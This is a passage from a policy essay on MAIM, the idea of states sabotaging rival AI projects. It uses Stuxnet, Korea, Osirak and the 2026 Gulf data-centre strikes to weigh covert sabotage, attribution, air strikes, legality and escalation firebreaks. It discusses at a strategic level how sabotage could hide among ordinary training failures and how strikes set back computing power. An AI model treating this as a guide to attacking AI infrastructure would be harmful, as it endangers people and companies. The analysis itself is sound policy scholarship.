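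Iran also built up its own hacking forces. In 2012 they destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and over the next year they disrupted the websites of American banks. Aanonsen notes that observers disagree about whether the attack on the banks was revenge for Stuxnet or for sanctions. So even victims who knew who had attacked them could not be sure what the attackers wanted them to stop doing.

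### What carries over to AI

Iran's centrifuges broke so often that engineers could easily miss the first signs of sabotage. Large training runs also go wrong by themselves, so a saboteur could hope to hide among ordinary failures. Sabotage would probably also take long preparation, as it did in Iran, where more than a year passed between the start of the sabotage programme and the first known attack. An intelligence recursion might last only months, so a state that hoped to interrupt one would need to have gained access beforehand. Because AI developers in different countries share many software tools, a hidden fault could also spread to companies the saboteur did not mean to target, perhaps including some in its own country.

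An AI project can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, but Iran had to replace its shattered centrifuges and had trouble buying parts under sanctions. Iran Times quotes an estimate that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, of which it had already installed about 9,000. The nearest equivalent in AI is a country under a chip embargo. American export controls would make American sabotage more effective, because China would find failed chips harder to replace than the United States would if it lost the same number.

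*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) uses Stuxnet to argue that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information networks. An AI project is largely software, which may make it easier to damage than a centrifuge plant, but it is also easier to repair if the developer notices the damage in time.

### Why rivals may keep the secret

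If the public never hears about an act of sabotage, the victim's leaders can decline to retaliate without looking weak. Sabotage has this advantage over an open attack regardless of how much it destroys.

*Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) argues that governments often hide their part in foreign wars to keep those wars limited. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly aircraft and operate anti-aircraft guns against the American-led forces. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon found out, but Washington kept the secret, for about half a century according to a review in Lawfare. Publicity would have strengthened Americans who wanted a bigger war. Moscow's secrecy also suggested to Washington that the Soviet Union meant to keep its role small.

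The same reasoning could apply if American officials discovered that China had ruined a training run. They could strengthen security, complain privately or sabotage a Chinese project in return, without having to satisfy an angry public. Leaders might find silence easiest after an attack that killed nobody, since experiments suggest that deaths affect how strongly people support retaliation.

But in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), two political scientists raise doubts that are more serious for AI than for Korea. John Schuessler observes that Carson's cases are wars that the great powers could lose without disaster. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence may care less about keeping the conflict small. Dan Reiter points out that secrecy limits how much a state can do. The army China needed to drive back the Americans in Korea was too large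 to hide. Sabotage that is quiet enough to stay secret might likewise do too little damage.

Governments also have less control over secrets in AI. American commanders in Korea could order their men to keep quiet, but an AI company's investors and customers will ask why its new model is late. Private experts exposed Stuxnet while the operation was still running.

Staying silent about sabotage does not end a conflict, either. According to Aanonsen, there had been more than fifty known cyber operations by early 2022 between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other. Some scholars think such operations relieve pressure for war. The operations may have done so for a time, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran, including Natanz.

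### Making a rival doubt itself

An attack cannot carry a threat if the victim doesn't know it is under attack. In Schelling's account, coercion works only if the victim understands which behaviour is causing its losses and believes the losses will stop if it changes that behaviour.

Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, describe another way that unnoticed sabotage might work. It could make a government give up by persuading it that its own project is failing. In their model the project is worth *V* if it succeeds, and the government suffers sanctions costing *S* if it continues. The government does not know its true chance of success, *b*, and judges it from early results, θ. Without sabotage, θ equals *b*. With sabotage, the results look worse:

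θ = *b* / (1 + γ)

Here γ is the strength of the sabotage. The government thinks there is a probability *p* that its enemy is not interfering, so it estimates its chance of success as

*p*θ + (1 − *p*)(1 + γ)θ

and gives up if *V* times this estimate is less than *S*.

Suppose sanctions would cost 30% of the project's value and sabotage would make its results look half as good as they should. If sabotage were impossible, the government would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. The possibility of sabotage changes that cut-off.

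| How likely the government thinks sabotage is | It gives up a sabotaged project if the true chance is below | It gives up an untouched project if the true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

Sabotage works best on a government that does not expect it. A government that expects it discounts bad results and carries on. It may even persist with a hopeless project that nobody has sabotaged, because it blames an enemy for its own failures. The saboteur may then have to keep attacking just to stop its rival from becoming more confident, and could end up worse off than if it had never been able to sabotage the project.

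The model makes sabotage look slightly better than it should because it leaves out that bad results are evidence of sabotage. If every true chance of success is equally likely at the outset, including this lowers the 55% to about 51%.

MAIM depends on governments expecting sabotage, but that expectation removes most of covert sabotage's power to discourage them. A state can advertise its ability to sabotage AI projects or use it secretly to make rivals doubt themselves, but it cannot do both very well. AI developers can also compare their results with those of competitors abroad. If a similar method worked for someone else, they have reason to look for a fault before abandoning their own.

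### Who broke the training run?

In nuclear deterrence, a country knows who has attacked it and can hit back at the right target. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI could make attacks much harder to trace, for example by imitating another country's coding style. They add that some attacks by AI systems may have no clear operator.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The saboteur wants to stop a project and already knows whose it is. A developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start, even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. This is deterrence by denial, and anonymity may make the threat more believable, since a saboteur that can hide has less to fear from retaliation.

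A failed training run is a good test of this reply. Suppose an American company's largest run collapses after two months. The cause could be a bug, a criminal seeking a ransom, or a rival state that wants the company to stop automating its research. Investigators then find traces of an intruder. Here is how their suspicions might change, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Cause | Likelihood before the investigation | Chance of finding traces if this is the cause | Likelihood after finding them |
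|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 90% | 10% | 59% |
| Criminal | 4% | 80% | 21% |
| Rival state | 6% | 50% | 20% |

A bug is still the most likely cause, because hackers often enter company networks for unrelated reasons. If nobody demands a ransom and the investigators rule out a criminal, the chance that a rival state was responsible rises to 25%. The company will probably fix what it can, improve its security and start again. The evidence gives it no reason to stop automating its research.

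Anonymous sabotage could still discourage the company by making failure more likely. If the run costs $2 billion and has an 80% chance of success, it is worth attempting if success is worth more than $2.5 billion. If sabotage cuts the chance to 60%, success has to be worth more than $3.3 billion. That might deter a company planning a slightly better chatbot, but it would hardly matter to a government that expects superintelligence to determine who runs the world. Abecassis also doubts that delay alone would deter a state with so much to gain, although a cautious leader might be reluctant to lose a huge investment.

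Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from researchers at RAND. About the worst that sabotage can do to a state is end its AI project, which the state would also lose by giving it up, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because the state has to spend money on protection, and threats tied to especially risky kinds of research may push it towards safer ones. Anonymous sabotage can make the state spend that money, but it is a poor way to steer research, just as it is a poor way to mark a red line. In principle, a developer could learn what to avoid if one kind of research kept failing, but a company makes too few large training runs for a pattern to emerge quickly.

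Uncertainty about the cause is also dangerous when there was no attack. Suppose that, because everyone has come to believe in MAIM, American officials start with a 30% suspicion of a rival state instead of 6%, and think a bug correspondingly less likely. If they found the same traces of an intruder and again ruled out a criminal, they would be 69% sure that a rival was responsible. If their initial suspicion was exaggerated, they might retaliate for a programming error.

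A saboteur could try to combine secrecy with signalling by privately telling the other government what it did and why. As in Korea, the two governments would know and the public would not. But any state can claim credit for a rival's bug, so the saboteur may have to prove its claim by revealing details that only the culprit could know. Those details would help the developer shut the saboteur out, and if it had only one way in, it could not repeat the attack.

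## Open cyberattacks and military strikes

A state that stops hiding its attacks can do damage too obvious to pass for a bug. It can hack or bomb a rival's data centre or the power station that supplies it. The victim's leaders usually know who attacked them, so the attacker can state its demands plainly. But the public knows too, which makes it much harder for those leaders to leave the attack unanswered.

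### Hacking in the open

In April 2024, according to War on the Rocks, hackers tied to Ukraine's security service took down a Russian data centre called OwenCloud.ru and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. The attack disrupted work at aerospace, oil and telecoms companies and in the Russian military. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on its networks. The two countries had been at war for more than two years, so the episode is weak evidence of how a country at peace would react.

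An AI developer would lose less from such an attack if it kept copies of its models elsewhere. Cutting off its electricity might work better, but large data centres typically have backup generators and batteries, as Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College explain in an article for the Modern War Institute. In December 2015 Russian hackers blacked out about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers took up to six hours to restore power by operating switches by hand. A similar attack on an American or Chinese grid could black out a town, where homes and businesses usually have no backup supply, while the data centre beside it kept running.

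An open cyberattack is also hard to repeat, because once the victim has seen the damage, it will try to find and close the hackers' way in. A missile doesn't depend on a flaw in the victim's software. A government whose one big cyberattack has gained it only a few weeks may therefore have to choose between giving up and using explosives.

### The proposals to bomb data centres

The best-known call for air strikes came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a March 2023 essay for TIME. He expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and he wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country that hadn't signed the agreement broke the ban, he thought the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. MIRI quotes the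 airstrike line at the start of its critique of MAIM. Critics accused Yudkowsky of encouraging violence. He answered that he meant states enforcing a law and opposed attacks by individuals.

Military strikes under MAIM do not require a treaty. As a precedent for preventive attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist but proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. The example is awkward because Russell mostly argued for threatening war so that Moscow would accept international control of atomic weapons, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to MAIM. Scholars still dispute how far beyond the threat he was willing to go.

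At an online event on 3 September 2026, a week after his report on AGI came out, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence would justify measures such as strikes on Chinese data centres. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with which weapons, and consider the risk of a general war. The options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. Stokes did not seem very worried about the practical side, and Wilkins quotes him as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But he was asking Washington to study the option, not recommending it, and he said that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-Chinese relations.

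The arms analyst William Hartung, who works for the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in the future. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, repeated Hartung's criticism and said that competition in technology was no reason to declare war. It also noted that a think tank's report is not American policy.

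Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, was less restrained, threatening that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese report. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but China now has a missile, the DF-27, that can deliver a conventional warhead precisely over intercontinental distances and reach American territory, according to *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (2025). Beijing could therefore retaliate in kind without using nuclear weapons, which makes retaliation more credible.

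### Enforcing a rule and acting alone

Yudkowsky's proposal and Stokes's both end with a bombed data centre, but the target country would interpret the two attacks differently. The members of Yudkowsky's coalition would have shut down their own large clusters first. A country that defied them would know which rule it had broken and could avoid an attack by following it. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre while American companies went on training bigger models, Chinese leaders would see an attempt to win the race. They would also have little reason to expect that obeying would keep them safe, and coercion depends on that assurance.

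The treaty does less to make a strike legal. Treaties bind only the states that join them, and Yudkowsky's rogue data centre is in a country that hasn't joined. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The Council could authorise a strike, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto one. In 2003 the United States and Britain failed to get the Council to back an invasion of Iraq, but they invaded anyway and said they were enforcing its earlier resolutions on Iraq's weapons.

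An enforceable ban would therefore need the support of all five governments. If they gave it, most of the remaining offenders would be countries too weak to start a world war over a data centre. An agreement would make air strikes safest where the great powers already agree, and would help least against a great power, which is the case that Stokes and the MAIM paper address.

### Is a training run an imminent threat?

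Strategists distinguish pre-emptive attacks from preventive ones. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike, and preventively when it fears what an enemy may be able to do later. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border, is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Leaders often describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive because pre-emption is easier to justify under the law.

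The traditional test for striking first in self-defence comes from a raid in December 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada to the American side of the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, a privately owned steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that self-defence could excuse this only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments accept that a state may act first if an attack is imminent, but some lawyers think the UN Charter is stricter and allows self-defence only after an attack has begun.

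A training run clearly fails Webster's test. It leads to an attack only if the run succeeds, the model is as powerful as the rival fears, and its owners turn it into something they can use against other countries and then decide to use it. This leaves the rival months to deliberate and several means to choose from, most of them lower on the ladder.

Some governments now define imminence more loosely. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed five factors for judging it, mainly with terrorist groups in mind. Britain adopted them in 2017. They make it easier, though still difficult, to argue that a rival's training run is an imminent threat.

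| Factor | A rival preparing to launch missiles | A rival training a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the attack would come | Hours | Months, if ever |
| How probable it is | High | Unknown |
| Whether it continues a pattern of attacks | Perhaps | No |
| How much harm it would do | Enormous | Possibly enormous |
| Whether a less harmful chance to stop it will come later | Probably not | Perhaps not, once training ends |

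A lawyer defending a strike would have to rely almost entirely on the last two rows and argue that the strike was the last good opportunity to prevent a catastrophe. The argument is not absurd, but China could use it against American training runs, which are larger. A rule that accepted this argument would hardly restrain anyone, because any state could use it against a rival that was about to become much stronger for any reason.

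A strike also becomes easier to justify legally as it becomes less useful militarily. It is most effective early in training, or before the data centre has opened, when the threat is still mostly a forecast. The threat comes closest to being imminent when the model is finished and its owners are preparing to use it as a weapon, but by then they may have copied it to many places.

Fear of an accident fits the law of self-defence even worse, because nobody is planning an attack. The closest legal idea is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if it does so to avert a grave danger. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters and spilled its oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off what was left, and no government protested. But the crew had gone and the ship was beyond saving, whereas the target of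 a strike on an AI project could be a working data centre worth billions of dollars. Lawyers also do not generally accept necessity as an excuse for attacking another country's territory.

### The bombing of nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes offer the best evidence of what force achieves against a rival's strategic technology.

| Attack | Delay | Retaliation | Effect on resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
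| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Ended the reactor project, but Iraq took another route | None at the time | Probably strengthened it |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | No known recovery | None | No known revival |
| Israel and the US on Iran, June 2025 | A few months to two years | Missiles at Israel and at a US base in Qatar | Less cooperation with inspectors |
| The US and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Hard to separate from the wider war | Missiles and drones across the Middle East | Too early to judge |

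Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Israel claimed self-defence, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer judged the results of the raid mixed, though it had looked like a complete success for years. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and Iraq did not yet have a committed weapons programme. Saddam Hussein secretly started one after the raid. Losing the reactor forced Iraqi scientists onto a slower and more difficult route, and they managed their work badly, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

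Her account suggests that a government can respond to a strike by making a half-hearted project a national priority and hiding it better. It does not prove that the raid was a mistake, since without the raid Saddam might still have decided to build a bomb and had a working reactor to use.

The strongest case for bombing is Israel's destruction in September 2007 of a nearly finished reactor that Syria had built in the desert with North Korean help. President Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence could not confirm a weapons programme around it. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for more than ten years, which let President Assad avoid retaliating without humiliation, much as Washington's silence about Soviet pilots had helped limit the Korean War. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and bulldozed the site. Israel had only one building to hit, and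 Syria could not easily replace it.

Iran had several nuclear sites and decades of experience. Israel attacked the sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon's spokesman soon afterwards said the delay was closer to two years. As with Stuxnet, the higher figure came from people defending the operation. Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which had taken years to produce and which Iran could have moved before the strikes. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, this time attacking its military and senior leaders as well.

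Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. States were most likely to attack or consider attacking when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign-policy interests. All three conditions fit China fairly well if the United States is the potential attacker. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets without nuclear weapons, and China has hundreds. The closer precedent is from 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, when Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they attacked China's nuclear sites, though they never did so.

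### Why the United States left China's programme alone

The American decision in the early 1960s about whether to attack China's nuclear program is closer than Osirak to the choice Stokes describes. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed it from declassified records. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. His officials considered air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan, and in July 1963 his envoy in Moscow raised the idea of joint action with Khrushchev, who was not interested.

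Other officials came to doubt that the danger justified an attack. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that China would probably be cautious with its bombs, and that an attack would only delay China because it could rebuild. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

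The test also exposed a serious mistake in American intelligence. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and had closely watched a plant at Baotou that they thought would produce the plutonium. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb had used uranium, which came from a plant at Lanzhou. American bombers could have destroyed the Baotou plant and left China's best route to a bomb intact. An agency trying to find the one data centre where a recursion is under way could easily make a similar mistake.

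The United States could risk being wrong in 1964 because it could still deter China after the test. People who would bomb an AI project reply that nobody could deter a rival with superintelligence, so waiting would be fatal. If they are right, the precedent is much weaker. But Kennedy also believed a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable, and the United States has now lived with one for more than sixty years.

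### How much an air strike would delay AI

Bombs can destroy chips, buildings and power equipment, but not what a company's researchers know, and copies of its models would probably survive elsewhere. Iran could move its uranium to protect it from strikes but, unlike a company with its models, could not make copies of it.

Spreading computing hardware across many sites also makes it harder to destroy. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, doubts that missiles, drones or even weapons in space could hit enough of a country's hardware. He has not yet seen a war game in which even air strikes halted AI development. But the biggest clusters are few and easy to find. Vogt and Kollars mention planned American campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. Each would use several times as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

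An example shows how much the number of sites matters. Suppose a country has 100 AI data centres and its total computing power doubles every ten months. In one version, a few sites dominate: the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. In the other, all the sites are the same size. The table shows how far back in time an attack would set the country's computing power.

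| Sites destroyed | If a few sites dominate | If all sites are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 4 days |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 weeks |
| 37 | 24 months | 7 months |

Destroying the ten largest sites in the uneven country would remove 56% of its computing power, leaving it with what it had a year earlier. Setting it back another year would require destroying 27 more sites. But if new chips kept arriving on schedule, the country would return to its old total in about six months. An embargo or a wrecked factory would slow that recovery.

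A raid on a single data centre might not start a war, but it would probably gain the attacker about three months at best. To gain a year or more, the attacker would have to bomb many places across a nuclear-armed country, whose government would struggle to distinguish this from the start of a general war. The smaller raid may be more useful as a step on an escalation ladder than for the time it gains. Abecassis suggests that an attacker could escalate step by step to prove its determination, until the other side takes it seriously.

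If Iraq is a guide, the target might also work harder afterwards. Both the American and Chinese governments leave much of their countries' AI development to companies. After an air strike, either might take over the most advanced projects and move them to secret military sites, where customers and investors would no longer influence the pace of the work.

### Data centres hit in the Gulf war

Armed forces have already attacked large commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centres. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). It was the first confirmed military attack on one of the biggest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone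 strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

The explosions damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the region can keep running if one fails. Iran knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had trouble.

The damage to AWS's data centers was worse than the "moderate" level that CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reported during the first weeks of the war. In September, AWS said it could not restore anything stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers in both countries lost data permanently (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond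 recovery in Bahrain*). Amazon can absorb the loss, since it planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but a company with all its computing power in one place could not.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS would not comment. An air force contractor said the United States keeps classified work in American-only facilities, though less sensitive data may have been affected. Vogt and Kollars think Iran also wanted to punish American companies and the Gulf organisations that use them, and to threaten more attacks if its demands were not met.

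Threats followed on 11 March, when a news outlet linked to the Guard listed 29 facilities belonging to seven technology companies. The same day, a strike on a Tehran data centre that held the Iranian military's payroll records disrupted soldiers' pay. About a month after the first attacks, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran later declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets.

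In the CSIS article, Emily Harding wants Washington to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and to answer the first one with decisive force. She would leave the list of companies vague. The promise might deter other countries from doing what Iran did, but it would also commit the United States to fight over buildings on foreign soil, and an adversary might not know which buildings were covered.

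None of these attacks was meant to stop an AI project, and all of them came after the war had started, so they are weak evidence about whether a peacetime strike would start a war. They do show that an attacker may treat a civilian data centre as a fair target if it suspects the centre of serving the enemy's armed forces, and a growing number of AI data centres serve both the military and the public. The attacks also suggest that the estimate of a year or more to recover from a strike is reasonable.

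### Burying, spreading and siting data centres

After the attacks, the Emirates began to consider putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iran had built its enrichment plant at Fordow under a mountain, and only the United States had conventional bombs big enough to threaten it. An AI data centre is harder to bury because it uses far more electricity than an enrichment plant and turns nearly all of it into heat. A one-gigawatt site has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat, so much of its cooling equipment has to be on the surface, along with the power lines. An attacker could shut the site down by bombing these, but the chips would survive, and the owner might recover in months without having to buy new ones.

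*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) puts more emphasis on spreading data centres out, and argues that governments should stop treating their protection as purely a cybersecurity problem. In the example above, spreading computing power evenly over 100 sites cut the setback caused by an attack on ten sites from a year to seven weeks. Spreading it out also makes training less efficient, because chips in distant buildings exchange results more slowly than chips in the same one.

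Both kinds of protection could make a frightened rival more dangerous. Small or buried sites are harder to monitor, and a rival that sees a company digging may assume the worst about what the site is for. Delaney's worry about perfect cybersecurity applies here too. If a government can neither hack a project nor destroy it with ordinary bombs, its remaining choices are to accept the project, threaten something else the other side values, or consider nuclear weapons.

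Siting data centres far from cities does not have this drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to set off a larger war. But it does not make the sites safer. War on the Rocks cites Ukrainian strikes on Moscow and the Gulf attacks as evidence that distance no longer protects a data centre. And because fewer people would die, a leader considering a strike has one less reason to hold back. A government that feared an attack most might prefer to build in a city, using its own citizens as a shield, although the laws of war require states to keep military targets away from crowded areas where they can.

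For now, companies choose most data centre sites for commercial reasons. Vogt and Kollars report that companies plan to build 67% of new American data centres in rural areas because energy is cheaper there.

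## Where the firebreaks lie

A state that bombs a remote data centre usually wants the fighting to stop there. Its rival can cooperate only if it can tell where the attacker means to stop and has a reason to stop there too. Most proposals for an AI escalation ladder assume that the gaps between rungs will meet both conditions, but some gaps are much better firebreaks than others.

### Three tests

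A good firebreak passes three tests: both sides can recognise the line, crossing it is a distinct event, and each side gains by respecting it as long as the other does. The 38th parallel failed the first test in 1950 because Washington did not know how much it mattered to Beijing. A slow rise in hacking fails the second because there is no particular day when anyone has obviously gone too far.

The last test is about self-interest, and the result depends on how long the rivalry will go on. Suppose that crossing a line gains a state *g* immediately but costs it *c* in every later month, because its rival stops respecting the line too. If *p* is the chance each month that the contest continues into the next, the state can expect to pay that cost for *p*/(1 − *p*) months. Restraint pays if

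*g* < *cp* / (1 − *p*)

The state stands to lose 99 months of its rival's restraint when *p* is 99%, but only four months when *p* is 80%. A leader who thinks superintelligence will settle the contest within months therefore has little reason to respect a line that would easily hold in an ordinary rivalry.

In the slide set *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, Schneider (2020), a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists features that make a threshold strong, including an agreed definition, a long record of restraint, and acts that are open and have direct effects. She also draws a distinction that matters a great deal for cyberattacks, between thresholds based on means, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, and thresholds based on effects, such as harm to civilians.

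Five lines on the AI ladder could be firebreaks, and Hendrycks and colleagues mark thresholds at roughly the first four in their diagram. The ratings here are judgements.

| Line | Can both sides recognise it? | Is crossing it a distinct event? | Do both gain by respecting it? | A case that blurs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching or interfering | Rarely | No | Yes, if they could check | An intruder in a cooling system |
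| Secret or open | Usually | Yes, but outsiders can cause it | Usually | A security company names the attacker |
| Digital or physical | Mostly | Yes | Probably | A cyberattack burns out equipment |
| AI facilities or everything else | Poorly | No | Yes, until attacks on AI fail | A data centre serves hospitals and the army |
| Conventional or nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | A missile could carry either warhead |

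### Watching and interfering

The same access to a computer system can often be used for spying or sabotage. An intruder in a data centre's cooling system, for example, might be measuring how hard the chips are working or waiting for an order to overheat them, and the victim may guess wrong. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a nuclear power could mistake espionage against its arsenal for an attack on its ability to retaliate. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, also explains that network reconnaissance and attack use much the same techniques, so one can quickly turn into the other.

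Both governments would gain if their spies only watched and didn't sabotage, since each would learn what the other was doing without losing any work. But neither can check that the other's hackers are following that rule, so neither can reward restraint or punish violations.

The line between spying and sabotage is easier for lawyers to draw than for engineers. International law has no general ban on spying, though almost every country punishes foreign spies under its own laws. The *Tallinn Manual* is a study of cyber law by experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that a spy who damages a system while getting in may break the law.

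In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi tried to set a limit on espionage by agreeing that neither country would hack companies to steal secrets for the commercial benefit of its own firms. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, and a government caught stealing an AI model would presumably claim that purpose.

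### Secret and open

An attack can be visible while its author stays officially unknown. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and crippled companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. Russia denied responsibility. In February 2018 the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military. If that made the attack an open one, the victims rather than the attacker crossed the line between covert and open, eight months after the damage.

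Both sides often gain by keeping quiet, as they did over the Soviet pilots in Korea, but they need everyone else who knows to keep quiet too. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes war games that CSIS ran with senior experts playing an American president's cabinet. In one, a cyberattack blacked out much of the American grid in winter. Private security companies publicly blamed Russia before the intelligence agencies had reached a view, and another company blamed activists. Some players wanted to accuse Russia and start retaliating anyway, with one saying, "We should be willing to jump the gun."

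### Digital and physical

The difference between hacking a building's computers and bombing the building is much easier to see, and governments have also used it to limit escalation. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that he said might have killed 150 people. The United States reportedly hacked Iranian military computers instead, and Iran did not respond with force.

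A cyberattack that burns out equipment is hard to classify as either digital or physical, because it does physical damage by digital means. In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator in a test using only commands sent over a network. Conversely, sawing through a data centre's fibre-optic cable is plainly a physical attack, yet it might do less harm than an hour of hacking.

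Farrell and Glaser (2018) point out that American cyber policy implicitly judges attacks by their effects, regardless of the means. On that view, a hack that kills fifty people deserves the same response as a bomb that kills fifty. They add that if only effects matter, a physical response will often work better than a cyber one. A government that held this view would have no firebreak between hacking and bombing, only one between small harms and large ones. In her slides, Schneider puts hacking with purely virtual effects low on the ladder, beside economic sanctions, but gives violent or openly conducted cyberattacks no definite place.

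### How Americans answer a cyberattack

Schneider and another political scientist, Sarah Kreps, tested whether the means of attack matters when the harm is the same. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each participant read about a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with consequences that varied in severity. According to their account in Good Authority, support for answering with air strikes when the attack killed thousands of Americans was as follows.

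| How the attacker killed thousands | Support for retaliatory air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

*Responding to Uncertainty*, a summary of related research from Stanford, says that Kreps and Schneider's 2019 paper reached the same conclusion and that it is unclear why people react this way. Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons. People may be unable to picture a cyberattack that kills thousands, because none has. They may doubt that anyone could be sure who did it. Deaths from a failed water supply also come days later, without an explosion.

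The difference of thirteen percentage points is real but not very reassuring, since two in five respondents would still have bombed the attacker. Other surveys also find that restraint weakens as harm grows. In an experiment by Leal and Musgrave (2023), Americans generally wanted to answer a cyberattack in kind, but supported harsher measures as deaths and economic damage rose. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports milder preferences among 800 respondents, of whom 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred offensive options that would escalate the crisis.

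Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, studied how people on the attacking side view different weapons. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to choose between hypothetical military strikes that differed in weapon, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. With the other features held equal, respondents preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes, and conventional strikes to nuclear ones. They often chose a strike with a more acceptable weapon even if it was less effective or would kill more people. Expected deaths still influenced their choices more than any other feature.

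Whether an attack kills people may therefore be a better firebreak than whether it is digital or physical. Libicki devotes a chapter of *The New Calculus of Escalation* to the gap between nonlethal and lethal war. A missile strike on an unstaffed building could stay on the nonlethal side, while a cyberattack that blacked out a city in winter might kill people.

### What happened in the war games

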